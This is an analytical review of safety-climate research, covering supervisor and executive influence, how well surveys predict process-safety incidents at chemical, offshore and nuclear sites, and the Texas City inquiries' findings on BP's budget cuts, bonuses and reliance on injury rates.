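*A systematic review of the safety climate intervention literature* (2019) screened 384 titles and reported little empirical research on particular interventions and their effectiveness. A few years earlier, Zohar and Polachek had searched three databases for any peer-reviewed study that intervened to improve an organisational climate, and reported finding none. That is odd, because Zohar's own 2002 experiment had improved safety climate scores, but it suggests that the field is small.

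### How top managers' priorities reach workers

Researchers mostly change how supervisors behave because supervisors are numerous, easy to reach and close to the work. Zohar and Luria's 2005 study of 401 work groups gives a further reason. In their model, top managers set policies and procedures, and supervisors turn these into instructions for specific jobs each day. Workers learn more about what is really wanted from a supervisor's daily praise, criticism and choice of shifts than from company rewards such as annual reviews or pay rises, which come late and are uncertain.

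They tested this by asking whether workers' ratings of top management still predicted safe behaviour once the supervisor's rating was known. The published correlations allow a rough version of the test:

- top management's rating and observed safe behaviour: 0.20
- top management's rating and the supervisor's rating: 0.41
- the supervisor's rating and observed safe behaviour: 0.38

About 0.15 of the first correlation of 0.20 runs through the supervisor, and about 0.05 does not, by the standard regression formula (0.20 − 0.41 × 0.38)/(1 − 0.41²). Zohar and Luria's fuller model, which also allowed for how hazardous each plant was, likewise found no significant effect left for top management's rating. This is a survey result, so it assumes that priorities flow downwards and that behaviour follows from them.

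Supervisors can change top management's message before it reaches workers. Written procedures never cover every situation, and safety regularly conflicts with speed. A supervisor who tells his crew to skip a step whenever they fall behind has in effect replaced the company's policy with his own. Supervisors have less room to do this where the work is routine and the rules are detailed. In such groups, ratings of the supervisor followed ratings of top management more closely, though the effect was small (accounting for it raised the explained variation from 22% to 25%).

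Work groups whose safety climate differed markedly from their plant's usually had the better climate. Zohar and Luria suggest this may be because top managers tolerate supervisors who go beyond company safety policy more readily than those who fall short of it, though perhaps only while the extra safety is cheap. If so, a conscientious supervisor can improve on company policy until doing so becomes expensive, and after that the level of safety depends on executives' priorities.

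Middle managers matter too. In another of Zohar's studies, described in the 2005 paper, when supervisors were passive or managed by reward and correction, their groups' safety climate varied widely with how much the supervisors' own bosses cared about safety. This supports the view that the section managers in the 2002 experiment were an active part of the treatment.

The broader research on what forms a safety climate also points to the people workers deal with directly. He and colleagues pooled 136 studies of 38 possible influences and found that safety climate was most strongly linked to interpersonal interactions, followed by general organisational climate and leadership. The links tended to be stronger in health care, where several of the trials took place, so the same training might have less effect in a refinery. Most of the 136 studies measured the possible influences and the climate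 at the same time, in organisations whose climate had formed long before. He and colleagues say these studies therefore cannot show which came first.

*Safety compliance on offshore plattforms* (2013), a Norwegian survey of platform workers, examines whether workers follow rules more closely when they see leaders involved in daily operations. The leaders they see are most likely based on the platform and are seldom the people who approve its maintenance budget.

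### Executives control different things

Most of this research measured behaviour on the shop floor, which supervisors are well placed to influence, and it is much less informative about the plant itself. In Zohar and Luria's 2005 data, the senior inspector's marks for engineering hazards correlated 0.46 with workers' ratings of top management but only 0.20 with their ratings of supervisors. Zohar and Luria had expected top management to matter more here, because assessing and controlling such hazards depends on its procedures. The questionnaire items reflect the same division of labour. In Zohar's examples in *Measurement and Improvement of Safety Climate* (2024), a good supervisor is strict about working safely "when we are tired or stressed", while good senior managers consider safety "when setting production speed and schedules".

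Top managers can be important to safety even if they influence behaviour only through supervisors. An executive who delays replacing a corroded pipe puts the night shift at risk, however good the foreman's safety conversations are. The trials could not have detected the effect of such decisions, because the treated and control supervisors at each plant had the same executives, budget and equipment.

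Zohar and Polachek say a weakness of their study is that it was restricted to shop-floor supervisors. They expect that feedback to senior managers would change behaviour at lower levels. The 2005 results make this plausible, but nobody has tested it with a control group. The usual evidence is the record of individual chief executives who put safety first, such as Paul O'Neill at the aluminium company Alcoa, but these single-company cases also lack a control group.

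A trial of chief executives that counted disasters would be impractically large. Suppose a refinery has a major explosion once in a hundred years on average, and a more committed chief executive would halve that rate (both figures are invented). To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.010 + 0.005)/(0.010 − 0.005)² ≈ 4,700

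refinery-years in each arm, or some 940 refineries on each side for five years. The real requirement would be higher, since one chief executive often runs several refineries and their results are not independent. Ordinary injuries are common enough for a much smaller trial, but boards would have to let researchers choose at random which chief executives to coach.

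## Do safety surveys predict leaks, fires and reactor faults?

Safety surveys predict leaks, fires and reactor faults to a modest extent. Sites where workers rate safety poorly tend to have more gas leaks, small fires and unplanned reactor shutdowns, and the clearer correlations are about as strong as those for injuries. But each study covers only a few dozen sites, and the results for management commitment conflict. US nuclear plants with better ratings for management commitment tended to have fewer faults, but the closest question in a survey of chemical sites had no predictive value.

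### Why researchers count small failures

Major disasters are so rare that researchers would have almost no data to compare with safety surveys. Suppose 62 refineries each have a major explosion once in a hundred years on average (an invented rate). In about half of all years, none would have an explosion. In most other years exactly one would, and the correlation between survey scores and explosions would depend on how workers at that one site had answered the survey.

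Precursor events happen often enough to analyse. Skogdalen (2011), in *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry*, reports over one hundred incidents a year in the North Sea oil and gas industry that could have led to a major accident. Many researchers count hydrocarbon leaks, which are accidental escapes of oil or gas. *RNNP and major accident risk*, a page by Norway's offshore safety regulator, Havtil, explains that gas from a leak that doesn't catch fire at once can spread over a large area and explode if it ignites later. The Norwegian industry uses the yearly number of leaks to judge how well installations contain oil and gas, although Røed, Vinnem and Nistov warn that companies must also understand why leaks occur to prevent them.

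Serious precursors to accidents are rare too. Norwegian installations reported 14 leaks of more than 0.1 kg/s in 2010. Twelve were below 1 kg/s and one was above 10 kg/s. These figures come from Hauge, Mostue and Kongsvik (2011), *Årsaksforhold og tiltak knyttet til hydrokarbonlekkasjer på norsk sokkel*, a study of the causes of leaks for the Norwegian regulator. Fixed installations had six process leaks above 10 kg/s from 2002 to 2009.

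Norwegian evidence gives some reason to doubt that small leaks and disasters have much the same causes, as researchers assume when they use one as a stand-in for the other. Hauge and colleagues sorted the immediate causes of leaks in 30 company investigations. Human error made up 53% of the causes of the smallest leaks but 22% for those above 10 kg/s, while technical faults rose from 36% to 57%. The difference may be chance, since there were only 13 investigations in the first group and six in the last, or companies may investigate large leaks more thoroughly. A physical explanation is also plausible, because a cracked pipe or a torn hose lets out a lot of gas quickly. If the pattern is real, a survey that predicts small leaks may mostly be predicting careless work on valves and flanges, and would be less useful for predicting burst pipes.

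### Sixty-two chemical sites

Payne had the advantage of studying a single company with many sites and one incident database. In 2007 a multinational manufacturer invited about 16,000 employees to take an online survey, and roughly half replied. Payne matched the answers of 7,728 respondents at 62 sites with each site's incidents in the year before and the year after the survey. It had 12 questions on process safety, including a few from a survey of BP's US refineries after the 2005 Texas City explosion.

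The company sorted its incidents into environmental releases, fires and explosions, and property damage. It also graded them by severity, from "learning events" and near misses up to Levels 1, 2 and 3. A Level 1 fire, for example, did less than $10,000 of damage. Payne left out Level 3, which for property damage meant more than $150,000, because these incidents were so rare. The study therefore has no results for the worst incidents.

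Here are the correlations between some of the answers and incidents in the following year. Negative numbers mean that better-rated sites had fewer incidents.

| What workers agreed with | Level 1 releases | Level 2 releases | Level 1 fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site does a good job of routine housekeeping | −0.28 | −0.42 | −0.44 |
| Safety problems in my work area are promptly corrected | −0.23 | −0.29 | −0.34 |
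| Systems are in place to prevent large backlogs | −0.14 | −0.25 | −0.17 |
| Site management focuses on process safety in audits and inspections | −0.01 | −0.04 | −0.04 |

Housekeeping was the best predictor, and the correlations with the previous year's incidents were similar (−0.26, −0.28 and −0.40). Payne suspects that the average worker can't tell whether every component of the process is in good repair but can easily see whether the site is well kept.

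The number of comparisons weakens these results somewhat. Twelve questions, three types of incident, four grades of severity and two periods make 288 correlations. Of these, 15 were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about 14. However, about half of the chance results would be positive, and they would be spread over the questions. All 15 were negative, and 14 of them involved housekeeping and prompt correction. The tests aren't independent, though, because a site that has many small fires one year probably has many the next, so a single accidental association can turn up several times. The housekeeping result is probably real, but it needs repeating at another company.

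Site size could also matter, since a large old site might have both more leaks and more mess than a small new one, and Payne reports no adjustment for it. Near misses and learning events showed almost no relationship with any survey answer, perhaps because staff report them unevenly, as they do injuries. A few sites also seem to have reported most of these events, since the standard deviation for environmental near misses was about five times the mean.

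The survey's closest measure of management commitment was its question about site management, which predicted nothing, with 24 correlations between −0.05 and +0.07. Payne suggests that some questions predicted nothing because the company was well run and its sites gave much the same answers. That might explain the result for the question about stopping to assess hazards, but not the result for site management, where scores varied between sites as much as on any other question in the survey, with a standard deviation of 0.6 against 0.4 for housekeeping.

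The wording may be a better explanation. Most operators see little of audits and self-assessments, and managers may concentrate their audits on the sites that are leaking, which would hide any benefit. Operators do see whether faults are repaired promptly, and repairs take money and time. The question about prompt correction is therefore arguably the better measure of management commitment, and it did predict releases and fires. However, this interpretation was made after the fact and doesn't change the original result.

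### Gas leaks offshore

*Safety climate and hydrocarbon leaks* (2011) surveyed 2,188 people at an oil and gas company with 28 installations. Installations with worse climate scores had more leaks in the 12 months after the survey, and also in the 12 months before it. The climate score explained more of the variation in leaks than technical indicators did.

That last result is surprising, given how many leaks start with equipment. In the company investigations that Hauge and colleagues reviewed, poor technical design made up 24% of immediate causes, and wear, ageing and poor condition another 21%. Both findings can be true, because technical indicators may be crude and a crew that works beside corroding pipes will probably give safety a low rating. The survey would then partly measure the condition of the equipment.

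With only 28 installations, a simple correlation has to reach about ±0.37 to be significant, so a study of this size can reliably detect only a fairly strong relationship. If the true correlation were −0.27, the uncorrected average between management commitment and later injuries, the result would be significant only about 28% of the time, and those significant results would overstate the strength of the relationship.

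*Analysis of root causes of major hazard precursors (hydrocarbon leaks)* (Vinnem, Hestad and colleagues, 2010) used data for the whole Norwegian industry. Companies there have reported precursor events to the authorities since 1996, and a national questionnaire asks all offshore employees about their working environment, organisational culture and perceived risks. Linear regression showed significant correlations between the number of leaks and safety climate indicators. Several earlier attempts to find the causes of precursors in such data had been inconclusive. This study may have succeeded because it was the most extensive to that point, but a positive result after several failures deserves a bit less confidence than one at the first try.

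Hauge and colleagues report that in the 2009 national questionnaire, 28.1% of offshore employees fully or partly agreed that production comes before safety in practice. Skogdalen found that the managers in charge of Norwegian installations had a more favourable view than other staff of how safety ranked against production. Surveying only managers would therefore give a rosier picture than surveying their staff.

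Safety climate scores may not give a manager a usable warning about one installation, even if they correlate with leaks across an industry. In *Safety climate as an indicator for major accident risk*, Kvalheim, Antonsen and Haugen (2016) checked whether earlier surveys could have predicted three serious close calls in the Norwegian industry. Only one of the three installations scored below the industry average a year before its incident. The changes from one survey to the next were so small that the researchers doubt managers would have acted on them. The study covers only three cases, and the researchers call its results inconclusive.

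Investigations of individual leaks provide little evidence about leadership, because they rarely identify management as a cause. Hauge and colleagues classified the causes given in 36 company investigations, and company or platform management made up none of the immediate causes and 5% of the underlying ones. Organisational problems such as poor planning, procedures and communication made up 65% of the underlying causes, and the researchers note that several of these can indirectly reflect failings by management. They also suggest that investigators may avoid blaming managers because they expect resistance. But the regulator's investigations of five of the same leaks divided the underlying causes between people, technology and organisation in nearly the same way as the companies' did.

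### US nuclear plants

*Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) is the most detailed study. Morrow and Barnes worked for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates US nuclear plants, and Koves worked for the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's own safety body. In the summer of 2010 they surveyed staff at 63 sites, or 97% of the operating US nuclear plants, and received 2,876 usable replies, about 46 per site.

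The survey had 60 questions in nine groups, and the largest group, with 20 questions, covered management commitment to safety. One of its statements was that people at the station "are routinely rewarded for identifying and reporting nuclear safety issues". Morrow and colleagues compared each site's average scores with 11 measures of performance in 2010 and again in 2011. One was the rate of unplanned scrams, which are immediate reactor shutdowns, usually in response to something unexpected.

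| Measure of performance | Whole survey, 2010 | Whole survey, 2011 | Management commitment, 2010 | Management commitment, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unplanned scrams | −0.37 | −0.27 | −0.34 | −0.25 |
| Inspection findings that suggest a wider weakness | −0.39 | −0.20 | −0.44 | −0.21 |
| Safety complaints to the NRC | −0.21 | −0.36 | −0.24 | −0.38 |
| Level of NRC oversight | −0.23 | −0.30 | −0.20 | −0.29 |
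| Impurities and corrosion products in plant systems | −0.27 | −0.45 | −0.27 | −0.45 |
| Events caused by human error | −0.36 | −0.22 | −0.38 | −0.19 |
| Output lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31 | −0.11 | −0.28 |
| Staff injuries | 0.01 | −0.25 | −0.01 | −0.23 |

With 63 sites, a correlation has to be about 0.25 or stronger to be statistically significant. Only the 2011 correlations test prediction, because about half of 2010 had passed before staff answered the survey. Morrow and colleagues say the same-year correlations tended to be stronger, which is true of scrams and inspection findings. But across all 11 measures, the average correlation with management commitment was −0.27 in both years.

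Some of these measures test the surveys better than others. Complaints to the NRC come largely from the same workforce that filled in the survey, so unhappy staff would produce both a low score and a high count. Inspectors who think a plant's managers are lax may be quicker to see a wider weakness behind a fault. Scrams, water chemistry and lost output depend less on opinion, and management commitment correlated with all three in the following year, at −0.25, −0.45 and −0.28 respectively. Scrams are still an imperfect measure, since shutting down is often the safe thing to do.

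The study compared ten survey scores with 11 measures in each of two years, making 220 comparisons. In the published table, 97 were significant, while chance would produce about 11. That is a much better record than the chemical study's, but the 97 results aren't separate findings because the scores overlap so heavily. Management commitment correlated 0.98 with the whole survey. Staff who thought well of their managers also thought well of communication and decision-making, so the study can't show whether managers matter more than other factors, such as training. Training had the strongest correlation with same-year scrams (−0.46).

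Morrow and colleagues tried to separate the nine groups of questions by putting them all into one regression. The coefficient for management commitment was −0.15 for scrams in 2010 and +0.44 for scrams in 2011, and neither was significant. Coefficients are often this unstable when the predictors nearly duplicate one another. Together, the nine groups explained 20% of the variation in the next year's scrams. But with 63 sites, nine columns of random numbers would explain about 15% on average, and the standard adjustment for this lowers the 20% to 6%.

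### Management commitment, process safety and injuries

In the nuclear data, management commitment predicts process-safety events about as well as it predicts injuries elsewhere. Its correlation with the next year's scrams was −0.25, compared with an uncorrected average of −0.27 for later injuries in the studies that Beus and colleagues pooled. The 95% confidence interval for the scram correlation runs from about −0.47 to zero, so the true relationship could be much stronger or absent. At the same plants, commitment correlated −0.23 with the next year's injuries. These results show no sign that commitment matters more for process safety than for personal safety, a difference one would expect if surveys captured executives' control over maintenance and equipment.

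At the chemical sites, by contrast, the correlation was about zero. With 62 sites, the confidence interval runs from about −0.25 to 0.25, so the result is compatible with a modest benefit like the one at the nuclear plants. The two offshore studies report on safety climate as a whole, without a separate result for management commitment. The evidence on management commitment specifically therefore consists of one question in one company's survey and one 20-question scale at American reactors.

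More data would help, but there may not be enough sites. Researchers would need about 105 sites to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of −0.27, and the nuclear survey reached nearly every plant in the United States with 63. Repeating the survey over several years would add data and help establish the direction of influence. At the chemical sites, past incidents correlated with the survey answers about as strongly as later ones did, and offshore, earlier leaks also went with worse scores. The doubts about reverse causation and shared causes in the injury studies therefore apply here. Morrow and colleagues say that a single survey can't establish cause.

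None of these studies isolates the effect of chief executives. Payne and the study of 28 offshore installations each sampled a single company, so all the sites in each study had the same top executives. Payne counts this as a strength because the company's safety goals and definitions of an incident were the same everywhere, but it also rules out comparing different top executives. In Norway, leak rates vary considerably between operating companies, and Hauge and colleagues found that the same companies kept having high rates. They consider the reasons hard to explain. Possible reasons include the companies' executives and the age and design of their platforms.

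## What did the Texas City inquiries say about BP's executives?

Together, two inquiries into BP's Texas City refinery found that the company's executives cut spending at an ageing site, responded weakly to repeated warnings about its condition, and wrongly took a falling injury rate as a sign that the site was protected against explosions. Unlike the survey researchers, the investigators could examine executives directly because they had BP's budgets, audits and emails.

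The fullest account is the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). The board is an independent federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but cannot issue fines. Its investigators interviewed 370 people and read more than 30,000 documents.

### The explosion of 23 March 2005

BP acquired the Texas City refinery, the third-largest in the United States, when it merged with Amoco in 1999. On the morning of 23 March 2005, operators restarted a unit that makes high-octane components for petrol. For more than three hours they pumped flammable liquid into a 52-metre distillation tower while the valve that should have drained it was shut. The liquid is normally about two metres deep. By 1.04 pm it was 48 metres deep, but the control room display showed 2.4 metres, and an alarm that should have warned the operators had failed.

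The liquid spilled into a pipe at the top of the tower, and its weight forced open three relief valves. These emptied into a blowdown drum, a vessel for catching emergency releases, whose stack was open to the air. The drum overfilled and liquid shot out of the stack. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007), in a statement released with its report, estimated that 7,600 gallons, nearly a full road tanker, escaped in just under two minutes. A cloud of vapour formed, and an idling pickup truck probably ignited it. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. All the dead were contractors working in and around temporary office trailers, which BP had placed as close as 37 metres to the drum.

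The operators made mistakes, but they were probably tired after working 12-hour shifts for 29 or more days in a row. One person was running the controls for three units. Overfilling had also become normal. In more than three-quarters of the tower's start-ups over the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the instrument's range, and no manager had reviewed the records.

### Two rounds of budget cuts

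In 1999 BP's Group Chief Executive, John Browne, set a target of cutting business units' cash costs by at least 25% from their 1998 level by 2001. The head of refining and marketing told his refining managers that this was more a directive than a loose target. One refinery's leader thought the cut unsafe and refused to make it in full. Texas City's managers reduced costs by 23% within a year. They cut maintenance, inspection staff, fire drills and safety committee meetings, and reduced capital spending on safe operation and legal compliance by 45%. The central training department shrank from 28 people to eight.

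Amoco had also cut costs at the refinery. Fixed costs there fell by 52% between 1992 and 1999, and BP owned it only at the end of that period, so Browne's target applied to a site that had already lost much of its budget. The refusal at the other refinery also shows that a corporate target did not fully determine what happened on site, although refusing took a manager willing to defy BP's head office.

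In late 2004, BP's refining executives asked their refineries to cut their budgets by another 25% for 2005. The head of Texas City objected and got less than half of the cut restored. The explosion came less than three months into 2005, so the second cut can hardly explain a faulty gauge or an old drum. It is better evidence of the executives' priorities, because they asked for it in a year when Texas City had three major accidents and three deaths.

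Maintenance spending at Texas City rose by 33% in 2003–2004, and Solomon Associates, a benchmarking firm, reported that the site spent more on maintenance than similar refineries. An executive who trusted the benchmark could reasonably have thought that the refinery was inefficient rather than underfunded. But much of the increase paid for breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns, and poorly maintained equipment is expensive to keep running. The benchmark included no measure of process safety, so it could not show whether the higher spending came from waste or from earlier neglect. Managers treated the difference as a gap to close, and in 2004 they adopted a goal of cutting maintenance spending by 25%.

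### The blowdown drum

The usual alternative to an open stack is a flare, which holds back any liquid and burns the vapour. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that a flare would have prevented the accident or made it much less severe.

Amoco and BP had several chances to install a flare. The blowdown drum's design dated from the 1950s. In 1992 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cited a similar drum as unsafe, but withdrew the citation in a settlement. In 1997 Amoco replaced the unit's drum with similar equipment, even though its own standards called for a flare when it made a major modification. In 2002 BP's engineers proposed connecting the drum to a flare, but the company chose a cheaper option. Texas City's managers decided to keep their open blowdown systems at about the time BP's head office in London was telling refineries to curb spending.

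Flammable material had escaped from the same stack in eight serious incidents before 2005, and the site's staff investigated at most three of them. They had also never completed a federally required study of whether the tower's relief system could cope with an emergency, and the study was 13 years overdue by 2005.

### Warnings that reached London

BP's staff, auditors and consultants described the refinery's problems every year from 2002. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board compared their reports with what managers did.

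| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| August 2002 | A study shared with London raised "serious concerns" about a major incident, after more than 80 leaks of oil or gas in two years | Site managers proposed a $150 million programme, mostly for pipes, docks and tanks outside the process units |
| October 2002 | A follow-up analysis blamed a decade of reduced maintenance spending | The head of refining wrote the same month that refining was in financial "crisis mode" |
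| September 2003 | Auditors found the plant in poor condition and doubted there was enough money to meet commitments | Managers had spent only a small part of the money for the listed projects before 2005 |
| March 2004 | London's auditors found problems with leadership and accountability in 28 of 35 business units | London ordered reviews of workplace hazards and vehicle safety |
| August–September 2004 | The site's process safety manager reported that it accounted for over 90% of BP's process-safety losses in refining that year | The site added overdue process-safety actions to its goals in early 2005 |
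| January–February 2005 | Consultants found "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents" | Site managers accepted the findings and asked London to restore $41 million in the 2006 budget |

In a document presented to the head of refining and marketing in July 2004, Texas City's managers wrote that they would rely where possible on people following procedures instead of on new hardware. They explained that this would save capital but leave a "shrinking margin for human error". Eight months later, operators departed from the start-up procedure and the tower, which had no automatic shutdown, overflowed.

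The consultants in the last row were from the Telos Group, which surveyed 1,080 employees and interviewed 112. Workers told them that managers worried too much about seat belts and not enough about catastrophe. On 15 March 2005 the site's safety staff listed a death at the refinery within 12 to 18 months as a key risk. On 17 March, six days before the explosion, the refinery's head told supervisors that safety performance so far that year "may be the best ever".

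It is less clear how much Browne himself knew. The Chemical Safety Board's chairman, Carolyn Merritt, said that the audits and studies went to executives in London and to at least one member of the executive board. But staff merged each refinery's report with others before it reached the top. The 2004 summary for the chief executive described "real advancements" in refining and marketing and left out Texas City's three major accidents and three deaths.

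Texas City stood out even without hindsight, because the site was responsible for nine-tenths of the division's process-safety losses. That warning was more specific than the March 2004 audit review, which found leadership problems at 28 units, most of which presumably did not blow up. A company of BP's size produces alarming audits all the time, so investigators who start with an explosion will tend to find warnings.

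### How BP set bonuses

Texas City's staff earned bonuses under the Variable Pay Plan, and refining executives in London approved the payments. Cost measures made up 50% of the bonus and safety 10%. In 2003–2004 the only safety measure was the recordable injury rate. If payments were proportional to each score, a site that failed completely on safety would lose the same share of its bonus as one that fell a fifth short on cost.

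Managers' performance contracts had the same gap. Their safety measures covered deaths, injuries, lost days and vehicle accidents, but not leaks or overdue inspections. Health, safety and environmental measures typically carried less than 20% of the weight.

Until 2003 the bonus formula also included the share of process-safety actions that staff completed, such as repairs recommended after an incident. That share fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004, and the site's process safety manager linked the fall to the change in the formula. A fall is what one would expect if people do what they are paid to do. But this was one refinery over two years, and much else was going wrong, so it does not show how much of the fall was due to the bonus.

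The deaths in 2004 did not lower bonuses at Texas City. According to the site's head, the refining vice-president in London was impressed enough by supervisors' safety efforts to raise the site's scores and everyone's bonuses.

### The Baker Panel

In the summer of 2005 Texas City had two more serious incidents, and the Chemical Safety Board issued its first urgent recommendation, that BP set up an independent panel on its safety culture. BP agreed and paid for the panel. James Baker, a former US Secretary of State, chaired it, and the other ten members included a retired admiral who had run the US Navy's nuclear reactors, a union safety official and several process-safety specialists.

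Baker, Bowman and colleagues (2007), in *The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel*, reviewed all five of BP's US refineries. In the Panel's charter, BP instructed it not to look for the root causes of the explosion or apportion blame, so its findings concern how BP managed process safety, mostly as the Panel saw it in 2006.

The Panel gathered evidence in four main ways:

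- Interviews: its members and staff spoke to more than 700 people, from hourly workers to Browne himself.
- Site reviews: technical consultants spent two weeks at each of four refineries, checking whether staff followed the safety systems or merely kept the paperwork. At Texas City the Panel relied mainly on an audit that OSHA had required.
- A survey: 7,451 employees and contractors, 72% of the workforce, gave their views on 65 statements about process safety.
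- Documents: Panel members and staff reviewed more than 340,000 pages.

The site reviews found problems that questionnaires would probably miss. At the Whiting refinery in Indiana, the consultants discovered pressure trapped between rupture disks and relief valves on one tower. A rupture disk is a thin metal seal that should burst when pressure gets too high, but pressure trapped behind it can prevent that. Operators had recorded the fault on seven of the eight valves every quarter for two years. BP corrected it quickly once the consultants pointed it out.

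The Panel's survey was new, so its results could be compared between BP's refineries but not with other companies or with BP's own past. The Panel decided that 60% or 75% positive answers were not good enough where a mistake could kill many people. It also judged, without a fixed standard to go by, that negative answers approaching 20% deserved managers' attention. Staff answered the survey in May 2006, more than a year after the explosion, so the Telos survey is the better guide to what Texas City workers thought beforehand.

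The Panel had weaker access to evidence from executives than from hourly workers. BP's lawyers sat in on interviews with corporate managers, who were not under oath, whereas hourly workers spoke without BP or union representatives present. BP withheld individual performance contracts, legally privileged papers and some emails, though it gave examples or oral briefings for some of these. The Panel was satisfied that the managers had been candid.

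### Five refineries under one chief executive

The Panel found a very open and trusting atmosphere at Cherry Point in Washington State, and a generally good one at Carson in California. It concluded that BP had not established such an atmosphere at Texas City, Whiting or Toledo in Ohio, though Texas City and Whiting seemed to be improving.

All five refineries had the same chief executive and board, so these differences must come largely from elsewhere. Local managers may explain some of them. History may also play a part, since BP had only one North American refinery in 1998 and acquired the other four by merger in the next two years. Some of the contrast may also come from how workers were chosen for interview. BP alone drew up the list of hourly workers at Cherry Point, where they had no union, while BP and the union compiled the lists together at the other four. The survey was open to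 the whole workforce, so it is less prone to selection bias.

The Panel also found that all the refineries had poor operating discipline, tolerated serious departures from safe practice, and seemed complacent about serious process risks. Corporate leadership is a more plausible explanation for failings found at every site. But the Panel made no findings about other companies, and its members suspected that others had similar problems, so these weaknesses might be common to the whole industry.

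### What the inquiries said about executives and directors

Baker and colleagues concluded that BP had not provided effective process safety leadership. BP's goal was "no accidents, no harm to people", but its leaders had not made clear what this required of refinery managers. They also had not held executives to account for process safety or defined how much executives needed to know about it. Refinery managers changed often, and head office issued so many initiatives that staff were overloaded.

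The Panel found that BP's executive management either did not receive information pointing to problems at particular refineries or did not respond to it effectively, but it left open which was the main failure. BP's directors were monitoring process safety, but through reports that managers had condensed. The Panel described a substantial gap between how well BP's safety systems worked and how well the company thought they worked. It judged that the directors had not ensured that managers ran an effective system. The Panel was measuring BP against best practice and said that it was not assessing whether anybody had broken the law.

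The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that Browne and BP's directors "did not exercise effective safety oversight", and that they or other senior leaders had cut budgets despite serious safety problems at Texas City. No director had specific responsibility for safety or a background in refining or process safety.

The inquiries differed most over money. The investigators concluded that cost-cutting, failure to invest and pressure for production had impaired process safety at Texas City. The Panel did not find enough information to say whether BP had ever intentionally withheld safety funding to cut costs, although it believed the company had not always provided adequate resources. Both can be right, because an executive who orders a 25% cut without asking what will go can weaken maintenance without meaning to, and the investigators found that BP's executives had made cuts without assessing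 the effect on safety. Whether those cuts caused the explosion is harder to establish, because that depends on evidence from companies that made similar cuts without a disaster.

### Why a good injury rate says little about explosions

The Panel's central finding was that improving injury rates gave BP false confidence that its process safety was acceptable. In July 2004, the Texas City site reported its "best ever" injury rate to the head of refining and marketing, even though leaks and other losses of containment there rose from 399 a year to 607 between 2002 and 2004.

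The mistake affected at least one decision in London. The vice-president for health and safety in refining said that executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but decided against it because its injury rate had improved. It is unusual to have an executive's own account of the belief behind a decision. The executives seem to have cared about safety but judged it by the wrong measure.

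OSHA's rate is the number of recordable injuries per 100 full-time workers a year, excluding deaths. BP's version included deaths but counted each as one injury. Nearly all the injuries in such a rate come from falls, cuts, strains and similar accidents. A hypothetical refinery with 2,000 full-time workers and 20 recordable injuries a year would have a rate of 1.0. If its managers ran a campaign on ladders and gloves but postponed replacing old equipment, everyday injuries might fall to 10 a year while the yearly chance of an explosion that would injure 100 people and kill 15 rose from 1% to 5%.

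| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Injury rate in a year without an explosion | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Expected injuries a year, explosions included | 21 | 15 |
| Expected deaths a year from explosions | 0.15 | 0.75 |

In 19 years out of 20, the managers will see their injury rate halved. The long-run average of injuries also improves, even though five times as many people are expected to die in explosions. More injury data would not correct the error, because the measure counts a sprained wrist the same as a burn from a vapour cloud and does not account for how rare explosions are.

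Personal safety and process safety need different work. Texas City's staff carried out 48,000 observations of one another's behaviour in 2004, under a programme that did not typically look at process equipment or management decisions. Such a programme may well prevent falls, but it does not keep instruments such as level gauges accurate. Postponing maintenance can even reduce injuries for a while, because fewer contractors are working on scaffolding. Fear can also lower the reported injury rate. The site's 2005 safety plan noted that staff were not reporting all incidents because they feared the consequences.

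Personal and process safety may still be related. A company that improves its maintenance, training and supervision may improve both, which would fit the survey results from the US nuclear plants. But a company that targets the injury rate itself, and pays bonuses on it, weakens any connection between the two.

In 2000, BP had a large fire and two other serious incidents at its refinery at Grangemouth in Scotland. Three senior BP process safety engineers, one of them Texas City's process safety manager, published the lessons in 2004, before the Texas City explosion. They wrote that measures such as days away from work were a poor guide to process safety, and recommended separate indicators for major hazards. The investigators found that several managers, including executives, knew little about these lessons.

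Like BP, OSHA relied on injury rates. It chose which sites to inspect largely by those rates, and carried out only one planned process-safety inspection at Texas City in the twenty years before the explosion.

### BP's response

In August 2005 BP promised to "do everything possible to ensure nothing like it happens again". It published its own investigation that December, committed to eliminating blowdown drums like the one that had overflowed, and adopted a policy of keeping trailers away from hazardous units. It also paid OSHA a penalty of more than $21 million, the largest the agency had ever issued. The Panel noted that executives had shown more visible commitment to process safety in the months before its report, and that BP had announced more money and staff for its refineries.

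The Panel was wary of relying on this, because BP had made promises before. In October 2000 Browne had told staff in the company magazine that BP would learn from Grangemouth and other incidents, but the Panel found that it had not fully applied those lessons at its US refineries. It therefore recommended that BP's directors publish progress reports and hire an independent monitor for at least five years to report to them annually on whether the company was carrying out its recommendations. It also recommended that Browne and his colleagues state clearly that process safety mattered and back this up with their policies and actions. The Chemical Safety Board asked BP to appoint a director with expertise in process safety.

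Other companies adopted some of the advice. After a 2018 explosion at a refinery in Superior, Wisconsin, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board noted that the site had required blast-resistant trailers for contractors during maintenance shutdowns since 2013, as the Board had urged the industry to do after Texas City. The monitor the Panel proposed for BP would cover only the five US refineries, and the company's next disaster, in 2010, was offshore.

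## What did the offshore inquiries say about executives?

Inquiries into the Piper Alpha and Deepwater Horizon disasters found that managers had accepted weak evidence that major hazards were under control. Occidental's managers took the absence of complaints to mean that procedures on Piper Alpha were working. BP's chief executive backed a much stronger safety system after the Texas City refinery explosion, but it had barely reached the company's Gulf of Mexico drilling unit when the Macondo well blew out.

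### Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988 gas exploded on Piper Alpha, an Occidental platform in the North Sea. Pipes carrying gas through the platform burst within an hour and a half, and 167 men died. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry.

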